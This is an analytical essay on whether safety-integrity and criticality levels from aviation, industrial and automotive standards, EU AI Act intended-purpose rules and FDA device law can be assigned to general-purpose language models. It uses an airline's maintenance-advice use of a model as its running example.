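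IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software in industry, grades functions and parts separately. A safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure rises too high, has a safety integrity level from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the strictest). A part, such as the controller or its operating system, can have a systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4. This grade is a measure of confidence that mistakes in the part's design will not prevent it from meeting the corresponding SIL. Engineers can use an SC 3 operating system in a SIL 3 function if they follow the instructions in its safety manual.

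A supplier can justify the grade by following the standard's development methods or by showing that the part has a good enough record in use. For existing software, the supplier can also assemble the missing evidence afterwards. The grade applies only to a specified job. If the supplier has shown that an operating system reaches SC 3 for keeping programs apart in memory, the customer cannot assume that its file encryption also reaches SC 3.

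ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, allows suppliers to develop a "safety element out of context", a part not designed for a particular vehicle. The supplier assumes a use, works out the safety requirements that use would create, and develops the part to meet them. Car makers use automotive safety integrity levels, which run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest.

A chip maker might assume, for example, that its chip will control power steering and must meet ASIL D. It requires the chip to report corrupted memory within 10 milliseconds and assumes that a separate circuit in the car will then cut the motor's power. The car maker has to check both points. If its steering needs a report within 5 milliseconds, or the car has no such circuit, it must change the car, have the chip changed or show that the difference is harmless.

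These standards show that engineers can grade a part before they know its final use. The chip maker still has to make an informed guess about the part's function, and it records that guess so that its customers can check whether it was right.

### Linux

Linux is the hardest of the conventional cases because nobody developed it to a safety standard or began with a full set of requirements. Its core, the kernel, had about 40 million lines of code by early 2025. Thousands of people contribute, and a new version appears every nine or ten weeks, usually with more than 10,000 changes. The FAA had earlier sponsored research into commercial operating systems because many were complex and their integrity was unknown, and Linux raises the same concerns on a larger scale.

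An industry project, SIL2LinuxMP, tried to bring a Linux system up to SIL 2. It developed assessment methods but did not produce a certified system. The Linux Foundation's ELISA project began working on the same problem in 2019. Its members analyse the kernel, build example systems and help write requirements for existing code. ELISA states that it cannot make a company's system safe and will not create a separate safety version of the kernel.

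Some companies have had their own Linux-based products assessed against specific safety levels. In May 2025, Red Hat announced that exida, a certification company, had certified its In-Vehicle Operating System, a version of Linux for cars, to ASIL B, the second lowest of the four automotive levels. Elektrobit, a supplier of automotive software, runs Linux alongside separate software that monitors it, and reports that the testing organisation TÜV Nord assessed this arrangement favourably for ASIL B and SIL 2.

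Each result covers one company's product, under the conditions in its safety documents. Linux as a whole has no level, and a car maker that downloads the latest kernel cannot claim ASIL B for it.

Suppliers could get this far because Linux has a definite interface, even though much of the specification was written late. Programs request services from the kernel through a few hundred system calls, most of which have manual pages. A program that requests the first 100 bytes of a file should receive those bytes, fewer if the file is shorter, or an error code. Engineers can write that requirement 30 years after the code and then test the code against it.

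### Could engineers treat a language model in the same way?

For all these parts, engineers can say what correct behaviour is where the part meets the rest of the system. Aviation assigns development levels to items, and EASA's definition of an item requires "bounded and well-defined interfaces". A supplier can verify a part against its interface without knowing how the customer will use it. The customer can then work out how serious each departure from the specification would be.

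A language model has a bounded interface in the sense that it accepts text up to a maximum length and returns text. A supplier can specify the format, the length and often a time limit, but this specification does not cover what the text means. If a mechanic asks which valve to inspect, "the left one" and "the right one" both meet the specification. The correct answer depends on the aircraft, and the supplier has no short rule that gives it for every question.

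An airline could limit the model's output to a list of approved part numbers and use an ordinary program to reject anything else, including invented parts. The model could still select the wrong listed part, and no one could measure how often that happened until the airline defined its troubleshooting task.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say their methods for AI closely resemble those developed for commercial software and "software of uncertain pedigree", whose origins and development engineers could not fully examine. Because nobody can explain a learned model's behaviour in detail, the strictest form of their approach does not rely on the model being trustworthy and uses other parts of the system to catch its errors. In the June 2025 version of the report, they also urge AI developers to provide interfaces that make this easier.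 They do not propose a criticality level for the model by itself.

European law requires some of the documentation that an integrator would need. Since August 2025, the AI Act has obliged most suppliers of new general-purpose models to inform companies that build on those models about their capabilities and limitations. The information must include the tasks the supplier intends the model for, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and how to integrate it. A component's safety manual contains similar details, but it also states which safety claims the supplier has verified and under what conditions, which the AI Act does not require.

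### Draft claims for the airline's model

The table lists draft claims and assumptions for the airline that uses a model to suggest troubleshooting steps to mechanics. The first eight rows are claims a supplier might make, and the last three are assumptions the airline would have to satisfy. The figures are illustrative.

| Claim or assumption | Can the airline verify it today? |
|---|---|
| The model is the exact version that the airline tested | Yes, if the airline runs its own copy and checks the file's digital fingerprint. With an online service, it has to trust the supplier |
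| Every draft has the agreed format and cites a paragraph that exists in the manual | Yes. An ordinary program can check each draft |
| The system returns a draft or an error message within 30 seconds | Yes. A timer outside the model can enforce this |
| The same fault report always produces the same draft | Yes, if the software, hardware and settings stay fixed |
| No more than one draft in 1,000 contains a wrong step | Partly. Tests can support the figure for faults like those in the sample |
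| Each individual draft is correct | No. Somebody has to check the draft itself |
| The model's other abilities cannot affect its drafts | No. Engineers cannot isolate and switch off everything the airline does not need |
| After an update, the model will be at least as accurate on every type of fault | No. The airline can only test the new version |
| The model cannot edit maintenance records | Yes. The airline can withhold access and test that the restriction works |
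| Staff submit only fault reports for the listed aircraft | Partly. A program can check the aircraft type, but not everything that staff write in free text |
| Mechanics compare every step with the approved manual | Partly. The airline can audit the checks, but habits may change between audits |

A supplier could make the first four claims without knowing anything about the airline. They resemble an operating system's specification and would be useful to an integrator. But a draft that satisfies all four could still send a mechanic to the wrong valve.

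The claim about the error rate concerns correctness, but the supplier cannot test it out of context because the test requires a representative sample of the airline's faults and someone who knows the right answer to each. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one draft in 1,000 is wrong, testers would have to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen drafts and find no errors. For one in a million, they would need about three million drafts. The result would not apply to another airline with different aircraft, and a mechanic could not use it to determine whether today's draft was wrong.

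The airline also cannot rule out interference from model abilities it does not use. A reusable software component may contain functions that a particular aircraft does not need, and the FAA requires the supplier and integrator to identify this deactivated code and the mechanism that keeps it off. Developers can filter a model's inputs and outputs or train it to refuse certain requests. But its abilities to write a poem and to describe a hydraulic fault are not in separate blocks of code, so engineers cannot disable one and show that the other is unaffected.

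Updates cause a similar problem. When a supplier changes a conventional component, the FAA expects an analysis that traces the change to the requirements, code and tests it affects, so engineers can decide what to retest. When a supplier retrains a language model, it adjusts parameters that the model uses for many tasks at once. Nobody can trace those adjustments to a list of affected answers, so good results on the previous version give the airline only weak evidence about the new one.

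The airline could keep using the version it tested, just as an FAA acceptance letter applies to one exact version of a component. Running its own copy would be the most reliable way to do this, since the supplier of an online service may withdraw an old version. But the airline would then go without later corrections, including fixes for errors its own tests had missed.

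## What would it take to assure a model for its worst use?

If nobody can list a model's uses, its supplier could simply assume the worst one. Aviation already classes shared items, such as operating systems, by the most critical function they serve. The proposal extends that rule from a known list of functions to every use that anyone could find for the model. If U is the set of all those uses, and s(u) is the severity of the worst outcome of use u, then:

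class of the model = the maximum of s(u) over every use u in U.

Assuring a model for its worst use is attractive because the supplier would do the work once, and no customer would have to wonder whether the assurance was rigorous enough for a particular job. Bloomfield and Rushby call worst-case reasoning a plausible approach when a model's applications are unknown. They think the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises AI companies made around an international summit in 2024, follow this approach by assuming hostile environments, very hazardous applications and catastrophic consequences. But they complain that nobody explained why these cases were selected. Other studies, which start from healthcare, law and education, identify quite different hazards, such as unfairness. Even if only the worst case matters, this approach needs some argument that nothing left off the list is worse.

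Critics can object that the rule is impossible to satisfy or that it is meaningless, and these objections need separate answers. A rule that a bridge must never fall is clear, but no builder can meet it. Builders could easily meet a rule that every bridge carry the same label, but the label wouldn't help anyone choose a bridge.

### Level A evidence without requirements

Suppose a supplier accepts the rule, decides that the worst use is catastrophic and sets out to meet the 71 objectives for Level A. It must first write requirements. It could write "the model shall give correct advice on any subject", but nobody has a test that covers every subject. It could instead write detailed requirements for one severe use, such as advice during an engine fire, but the evidence would then cover only that use. A model that always names the right engine may still give a mechanic the wrong torque for a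 bolt, and the assigned level was supposed to cover both uses.

Full structural coverage would be easy to achieve, but it would tell the supplier almost nothing about the model's answers. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and consists mostly of arithmetic on the model's parameters. It contains few decisions like "if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up", so a modest set of prompts might exercise most of the code. The answers depend on the parameters, which structural coverage does not measure.

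In their dependability report, Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks. Developers show that the specifications match the requirements, that the program matches the specifications, and that anything in the program that did not come from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. In conventional software, the third task covers extra code, such as the unused functions in a mathematics library. If a model has no requirements, the task covers everything in it, and the supplier would be back to its original problem of showing that every ability of the model is harmless in every setting.

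Level A also addresses the wrong danger if the worst use is deliberate. Rigorous development makes a function less likely to go wrong, but when somebody asks for help with a weapon, the harm comes from a correct answer. More rigour in getting answers right would only make that answer more dependable. For this case, the supplier can write a prohibition, such as "the model shall not explain how to make a nerve agent". The objection about missing requirements has less force here, because a prohibition does not depend on knowing the model's function. But the supplier must still show that the model obeys the prohibition whatever people type.

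### How long the tests would take

A supplier without requirements might hope to rely on a long enough record of trouble-free operation. The length it needs follows from a short calculation. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below some limit r, testers must run the system for so long that, if its rate were r, they would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failure:

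e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, t is about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A single failure during that time raises the total to about 4.7/r. The same formula, with drafts in place of hours, gives the 3,000 troubleshooting drafts that the airline's testers would have to examine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated an even longer time because they applied the limit of 10⁻⁹ to a ten-hour flight rather than one hour. One copy of such software would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

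Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing time enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyses failures during tests of a command and control system. Reaching an estimated 289 hours between failures took 6,380 hours of testing, about 22 times as long. Reaching 1,054 hours took 74,364 hours of testing, about 70 times as long. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the software less.

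Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer who knows nothing else about a system can conclude from a failure-free record. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). This chance is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer must see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

Letting three separately written programs vote would not shorten the testing, because testers would still have to observe the system for as long as before to show that joint failures are rare enough. If each program gave a wrong answer to one input in a million, and their errors were independent, two would be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more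 often than independence would predict. Language models that learned from much the same text are unlikely to be more independent than those 27 programs.

### Machine time and judgement

Suppliers of language models have one advantage over aircraft manufacturers, since they can run many copies at once. A million copies would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. But somebody must then decide which answers were wrong. If the target is one bad answer in a billion, testers have to judge 3 billion answers, which would take 25,000 years of full-time work at a minute each. Another model could do the judging, but it would miss any errors caused by blind spots it shared with the first.

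The test might also end early because the model makes too many errors. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, compared the strictest industrial level, SIL 4, with the learned classifiers of the time. A SIL 4 safety function is allowed to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Classifiers for common tasks were typically wrong between once in ten and once in 1,000, even after developers had applied many of the usual measures to reduce errors. Newer models may do better on many tasks, but a supplier that wants to claim a rate of 10⁻⁹ needs a much larger improvement than SIL 4 would require.

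Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. This exception could apply to the airline's engine-fire adviser. Suppose that an engine catches fire once in a million flight hours, that the adviser stays switched off at all other times, and that any wrong advice is catastrophic. To keep such accidents below one in a billion flight hours, the adviser must be wrong in fewer than one fire in 1,000. About 3,000 realistic simulated fires without an error would support that claim at 95 per cent confidence. The model's supplier cannot make the same calculation because it does not know how often, or for what purposes, people will depend on the model.

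### What later research has answered

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini also considered, besides tests, experience with similar products, calculations from the reliability of a system's parts, and mathematical proofs. They concluded that even all this evidence combined would fall far short of what some real systems needed. Statisticians have since shown how to calculate what careful development can add to a record of successful tests. Suppose careful development has made engineers 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, conservative Bayesian inference then allows them to conclude from n hours without failure that the system will probably run for another 10n hours without failure. For a fleet of airplanes, they also do not need evidence covering its whole life before the first flight. If the first few airplanes will fly 100,000 hours in their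 first year, 10,000 hours of tests without failure are enough to begin, and each year of safe operation then provides evidence for the next, when the fleet will fly more hours.

Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that early users bear more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but consider the method sound if there are good grounds for the initial confidence. Those grounds come from understanding how the system works, and they judge that kind of understanding infeasible at present for machine learning. The supplier of a language model therefore lacks them and is back to an even chance of doubling its failure-free record.

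In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt shifted from the number of tests to whether the simulation was realistic and whether outputs were correctly judged right or wrong. They still thought their basic message was valid, and they noted that requirements were getting stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear plant was allowed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while another acknowledges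 that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Some newer results make long records less reassuring. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that tests are independent. As perfect results accumulate, this assessor's confidence can rise, peak and then fall towards zero. One explanation is that testers would also see an extremely long run of successes if each test more or less repeated the last. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record failures but not their type, such as a false alarm or a missed danger. Even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An airline that counted "wrong drafts" without noting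 what was wrong would face the same problem.

Researchers have also found ways to estimate very small probabilities in language models without waiting for the event to occur. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's parameters so that the event becomes common, then correct for the alteration. If an output is ten million times more likely in the altered model, each occurrence counts as one ten-millionth of an occurrence. If the altered model produces such outputs once in 100 attempts, the estimate for the original is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹. For their rarest and most easily checked events, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift sampling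 effort towards partial answers that seem to be leading to the event.

This is real progress in reducing the computation that sampling requires. But Yang and colleagues tested two small models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters, and for the smaller one their probability estimates for the rarest events could be about 16 times too high or too low. They also fixed the prompt and defined the event in advance. A supplier could use this method to estimate how often its model names a particular chemical in reply to a particular question, but not how often it gives any catastrophic answer to any user.

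The probability also depends on the users. *SCARCE* (2026) asks how often a model will violate its safety policy if a given fraction of its users are trying to make it do so. Suppose ordinary users trigger a violation once in a billion messages and hostile ones once in 1,000. If one message in 10,000 comes from a hostile user, the overall rate is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the rate for ordinary users. If one in 100 does, the rate is about 10⁻⁵. The model is the same in both cases, so its violation rate can only be stated for a given mix of users.

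### Harm beyond aviation's top class

Aviation's severity scale stops at "catastrophic," which covers the loss of an aircraft with 300 people aboard, because no single airplane can do much worse. The worst use of a general-purpose model might be to help somebody start an epidemic. Level A would be the highest level available for such a model, but nobody designed Level A for harm that large.

An accident that kills 300 people and happens at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour causes an average of 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. An event that kills 3 million people would have to happen at a rate of 10⁻¹³ per hour to cause the same average. By the formula above, testers would need 3 × 10¹³ hours without a failure, or about 3.4 billion years, to support a claim that the rate is that low.

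No regulator sets targets this way. Aviation regulators apply the same limit to an airliner with 100 seats as to one with 400. Many people would also consider one disaster with 3 million deaths far worse than 10,000 separate crashes with the same total. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risks from a future artificial general intelligence might call for a target of 10⁻¹², but they call all such allocations speculative. Some real requirements are that strict. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini mentioned a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in 10¹² hours, though showing that a processor meets such a requirement is much harder than writing it into a contract.

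A rate per hour also describes deliberate misuse poorly. Hardware failures occur more or less at random, but an attacker tries prompts until one works and may then tell others how to do it, after which the harmful answer is no longer rare.

### Level A for everything

The airline, which uses one model for four jobs, best illustrates the charge of meaninglessness. The maximum-severity rule gives all four jobs the class of the worst use anyone could make of the model.

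| Use | Level for this use | Level under the maximum rule | Additional DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Summarises passenger feedback | E | A | 71 |
| (b) Drafts troubleshooting steps | C | A | 9, and 25 more need independence |
| (c) Advises during an engine fire | A | A | None |
| (d) Edits any maintenance record | A | A | None |

For passenger feedback, the airline would have to produce evidence for 71 objectives, 30 of them with independent checks, to prevent errors such as misleading a manager about the catering. It would more likely ignore the rule or give up the tool. If it gave up the tool and staff read only a sample of the letters, they might miss the one about the rattling wing panel. If it did comply, its engineers would spend months on food complaints that they could have spent on the engine-fire adviser. Criticality levels exist to direct effort to where mistakes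 do most harm, which they cannot do if every use is rated A.

The rule would put AI models in more than one class. A small program that can only sort letters by topic, for example, could not help with a weapon or an engine fire. The class could separate capable models from limited ones, if evidence of capability can show which is which, but not one capable model from another or a trivial use of a model from a dangerous one.

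Customers also use a level to learn what the developer has achieved. "Level A" on the altitude software means that its developer has checked it against requirements for displaying altitude. A model with no requirements can't be checked this way, however careful its developer is, so a customer couldn't learn from "Level A" what the developer had achieved.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that companies and governments study representative uses as well as the worst ones, and work through the hazards and safety requirements of each. They argue that this is the only way to find out whether a proposed assurance method is likely to be adequate. This approach would not assign one class to the whole model, but it would produce testable requirements.

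### The worst credible use

Defenders of worst-case assurance can reply that engineers should plan for the worst credible use, meaning the most harmful one with a plausible route to harm, rather than the worst use imaginable. To establish a route, an assessor has to say who would use the model, how they would get access to it, what it would give them that they lacked, and what else would have to go wrong before anyone was hurt.

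The assessor can dismiss the imaginable but absurd possibility that the airline's feedback tool causes a crash by persuading the catering manager to sabotage an engine. But it is quite credible that a mechanic will type a question about a hydraulic leak into the same tool. If the tool accepts free text, its worst credible use is unchecked maintenance advice, which warrants at least Level C. If the airline removes the text box and feeds in passengers' letters automatically, the mechanic cannot ask it questions, and the tool can return to Level E as long as safety reports reach the engineers separately.

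The drafts for mechanics could move the other way, from Level C to Level A, if audits showed that mechanics had stopped checking them.

So the classes differ again, and they change with what the airline does. However, the assessor has classified four installations of the model, each with its own users and connections. A supplier that offers the model to the public has to consider everyone's routes at once, so the worst credible use may be nearly as bad as the worst imaginable one.

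There is also no agreed test of what counts as credible. Calling a possibility credible is a judgement about its likelihood, though the assessment was supposed to consider only severity, and there is no number that others can check. An assessor under pressure to approve a system can therefore dismiss any inconvenient possibility as not credible.

### Design-basis accidents

Nuclear engineers cannot examine every possible earthquake, flood or aircraft impact, so they choose a worst case of each type, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand it. These worst cases are called design-basis events. The equivalent for security is a design-basis threat, which describes the attackers that a plant must resist. Bloomfield and Rushby present the approach as a systematic way to deal with an unlimited number of possibilities, but warn that it may be difficult to list enough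 events for AI.

A model's supplier could use the same method. It might state that its safeguards should resist a lone user with a biology degree, unlimited prompts and no access to the model's parameters. Testers could then try to defeat the safeguards under those conditions, and outsiders could argue that the supplier had assumed too weak an attacker. That would be much better than an unexplained worst case.

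The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan shows what can happen when an event exceeds the design basis. The original design allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and the operator, TEPCO, later raised its estimate to about 6 metres. On 11 March 2011, a huge offshore earthquake caused a tsunami that reached around 14 to 15 metres at the site. It flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment, the cooling systems lost power, and three reactor cores melted.

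In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a great earthquake off the Fukushima coast could send a wave of more than 15 metres to the site. The company asked for further study and had not raised its defences when the tsunami struck in 2011. Bloomfield and Rushby divide events beyond a design basis into those nobody had thought of and those that were known but judged incredible or set aside. The tsunami was of the second kind. The method of bounding the worst case worked as intended, but it depended on a judgement of what was credible, and that judgement was wrong.

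After the accident, regulators in several countries required plants to prepare for events beyond their design basis. Operators in the United States now keep portable pumps and generators that can cool a reactor if the permanent equipment fails. A model's supplier could similarly prepare to withdraw access quickly or warn the authorities, but it could not recall a model whose parameters it had already published.

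A model's supplier also has less evidence to work from than a nuclear engineer. Old records and layers of sand show how far past tsunamis reached, and coastlines change slowly. Language models have a short history, and each new version may be able to do things its predecessor could not. Unlike a tsunami, an attacker who knows what the supplier has tested can also try something else.

### When every user can reach the worst use

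Another reply is that all capable models would indeed get the same high class, but that this is not a fault. The software that controls a modern airliner's flight surfaces is Level A whichever manufacturer builds it, and that label is still meaningful even though it doesn't distinguish one airliner from another. If anyone with an account could use a model to plan an epidemic, the highest class would be correct for that model and for every other model that could be used the same way.

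The case for assuring a model for its worst use depends on users being able to reach that use, and it is stronger for misuse than for mistakes. Any member of the public can try to misuse a capable chatbot, so the supplier has reason to protect all its chatbots to the same high standard. The harm from a mistake depends on who relies on the answer. If an airline uses a model to summarize passengers' letters, nobody relies on those summaries to fly an airplane, and concern that someone could use the model to start an epidemic doesn't change how carefully the airline needs to check them.

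Both kinds of harm can matter in the same installation. If the airline runs its own copy of the model, someone could steal the file and use it for anything. The airline could then sensibly base its protection of the file on the worst use, but the summaries would still only need to be as accurate as the catering manager requires.

Assuring a model for its worst use is therefore meaningful where somebody has described an installation and its worst credible use, or where the public really can reach the model's worst use. A Level A certificate that names no use is still meaningless. None of the three replies answers the charge that such assurance is impossible. Somebody can write requirements for a shorter list of credible or design-basis uses, but the evidence then covers only those uses. A uniformly high class may correctly reflect how much assurance a model needs, but the supplier still has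 no way to provide it.

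## Can limiting the permitted uses bound the severity?

An assessor who cannot classify a model for every possible use could classify it only for the uses somebody has permitted. If P is the set of permitted uses, and s(u) is again the severity of the worst outcome of use u, then:

class of the installation = the maximum of s(u) over every use u in P.

Limiting the permitted uses applies the worst-use rule to a much shorter list of uses. If an airline permits only summaries of passenger feedback, the list has one entry and the installation stays at Level E.

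There are good reasons to classify each use rather than the model. Advice to shut down the healthy engine is equally dangerous whether it comes from a language model, a misprinted checklist or a colleague. An assessor can therefore classify the use before anyone has chosen a model, and the class stays valid when the supplier releases a new version. Classifying by use also assigns the work to people with the necessary information, since the airline, unlike the supplier, knows whether its mechanics check the drafts.

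However, the class is valid only if people keep to the list. A rule that people sometimes break makes severe outcomes less frequent but does not limit how severe they can be. Suppose staff make 10,000 entries a month in the feedback tool, and one in 1,000 is a mechanic's question about a repair. If the airline forbids such questions and this prevents nine out of ten, one a month will remain, and a wrong answer to it could do as much damage as before.

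### From the hazards of a model to the hazards of a use

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tried to analyse the hazards of Codex, a language model that writes computer code and that customers could use in many ways. Safety engineers normally begin such an analysis knowing roughly what a system can do and how it fails. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested its abilities first. Codex handled two or three related variables in a program but did poorly with four or more, and when several processes had to run at once.

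The team then gave each hazard a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). These letters are unrelated to aviation's Levels A to E. The table shows three hazards from the team's simplified example and the decision that follows from each rating.

| Hazard | Rating before controls | Examples of controls | Rating after controls |
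|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps a hostile group build a weapon or aerospace system | 1E: acceptable with management review | Limit how fast people can use Codex | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that discriminates between groups of people | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | Usage policies, blocked outputs | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |
| Codex adds more bugs to code that already has some | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | Tools that check code for errors | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |

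The weapons hazard was acceptable only because the team judged it improbable, given that Codex could handle only narrow tasks. The team warned that the risk might grow as the model improved. The team's severity scale is also hard to compare with aviation's, because its top category includes both death and "direct harm", which the team defined broadly enough to include abusive text that makes somebody suffer.

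The bigger difficulty in choosing a criticality level is that each hazard has the same rating for every customer. A bug that Codex adds to a cabin map falls under the same 2B as one it adds to a pilot's flight display.

Khlaaf (2023) later criticised the framework herself in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits. She said it was unclear how to apply the framework across many applications, especially for general-purpose models. She also thought its sources of hazards, such as "application" and "system design", were too broad to help assessors find hazards systematically.

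Khlaaf's solution was to borrow the operational design domain from automated driving. A car's domain might be highways in clear weather, and evidence that the car is safe there does not show that it is safe on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf argues that without such limits nobody can evaluate the risks of a general-purpose model, because it has too many applications. She calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She points out that aviation authorities approve a particular design against specific requirements and have no standard way to assess "generic" vehicles. She sees no reason to require assessors to evaluate a model for every conceivable task before approving it for one.

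Khlaaf describes a domain under five headings. The table applies them to the airline's troubleshooting drafts, as an illustration.

| Heading | Entry for the troubleshooting drafts |
|---|---|
| Application | Maintenance of two listed aircraft types |
| Users and agents | Mechanics who read the drafts and check them against the manual |
| Vector (the part of the system through which harm could arise) | Fault reports that mechanics type in their own words |
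| Protected characteristics | Language, because some mechanics write in their second language |
| Assets | The aircraft and their maintenance records |

Assessors then look for hazards in combinations of entries. Here, by considering the vector and language headings together, they can see that the model might misread an awkwardly worded report and send a mechanic to the wrong pump. An engineer who thought only about the model's average accuracy could easily miss this hazard. Khlaaf gives the example of a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent people with darker skin, so it was more likely to miss their cancers.

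Fixing the application saves assessors a lot of work. Khlaaf lists 17 applications, 8 main kinds of user or agent, 6 kinds of vector, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset. Choosing one entry from each list gives 108,528 combinations, but only 6,384 remain once the application is fixed. Assessors can quickly dismiss most of those, and although they may need to add more detailed entries, the list is finite.

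Trail of Bits (2023) repeated the proposal in its response to a US government consultation, arguing that there can be no AI accountability "without a defined context". It wanted auditors to test a system against claims about what it is supposed to do, instead of relying on narrow benchmarks.

A self-driving car, however, can compare its position with a map, detect heavy rain, and stop if it is about to leave its operational design domain. A language model asked about a valve has no sensor to detect whether a mechanic will act on the answer. Unless engineers add a technical restriction on access, the model's operational design domain is only a document of instructions for users.

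### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

European law also starts from the use. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, the Act sets rules for "specific uses of AI". A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a check by an independent body. It also counts as high-risk if its use is on a list that includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can have a loan. (The Act has a separate category for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which depends on capability.)

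Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider intends. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Regulators look for the intended purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Act's definition applies to a chatbot that its provider advertises as useful for almost anything. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The whole system then counts as high-risk. This applies particularly where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

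A provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by forbidding a use in its terms of service. Suppose the terms forbid customers to rank job applicants with a chatbot, but the provider's website shows a recruiter doing exactly that. The Commission would go by the overall presentation and class the chatbot as high-risk. To stay out of the category, the provider has to state the limits on use clearly and keep all its materials consistent with them.

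These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In mid-November 2026, the recruitment guidance in Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft.

The high-risk rules will not apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027, or to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, but technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market on the relevant date will generally fall under the rules only if somebody significantly changes its design afterwards.

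The Act also covers customers who change a system's purpose. Suppose a provider has consistently excluded recruitment from the uses of its chatbot, so the chatbot is not high-risk. If the airline then sets it up to rank applicants for cabin-crew jobs, the airline makes the system high-risk and takes on the legal duties of a provider. Having a manager sign off each ranking isn't enough to avoid those duties. Legal 500 reports that, under the draft guidelines, the class of a recruitment system depends on its actual influence on the decision, and a formal human decision at the end may not change it. Aviation assessors would similarly ask how much the system's drafts influence the mechanic who is supposed to check them.

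It is less clear what happens if one recruiter pastes a few applications into the passenger feedback tool without telling anyone. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility shifts. That shift determines who has to do the safety work and who is liable if nobody does it, but a qualified applicant whom the model wrongly rejects loses the job regardless of who is responsible.

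The high-risk category is also too coarse to serve as a criticality level, which engineers use to decide how thoroughly to test a system. It can include both exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery, because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

### Intended use in US medical-device law

In the United States, software is a medical device if somebody intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. Under its rule 21 CFR 801.4, intended use refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent includes labels, advertisements, spoken claims, the product's design and how the company distributes it. If a company advertises a language model as a way to identify rashes, that is strong evidence that the product is a device. Another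 company could sell the same model for writing letters without providing any such evidence.

A company's knowledge of how people use its product can also count as evidence of the use it intends, but the FDA limits this. Once a device is lawfully on the market, the company's knowledge that health professionals use it in a new way does not by itself prove that the company intends that use.

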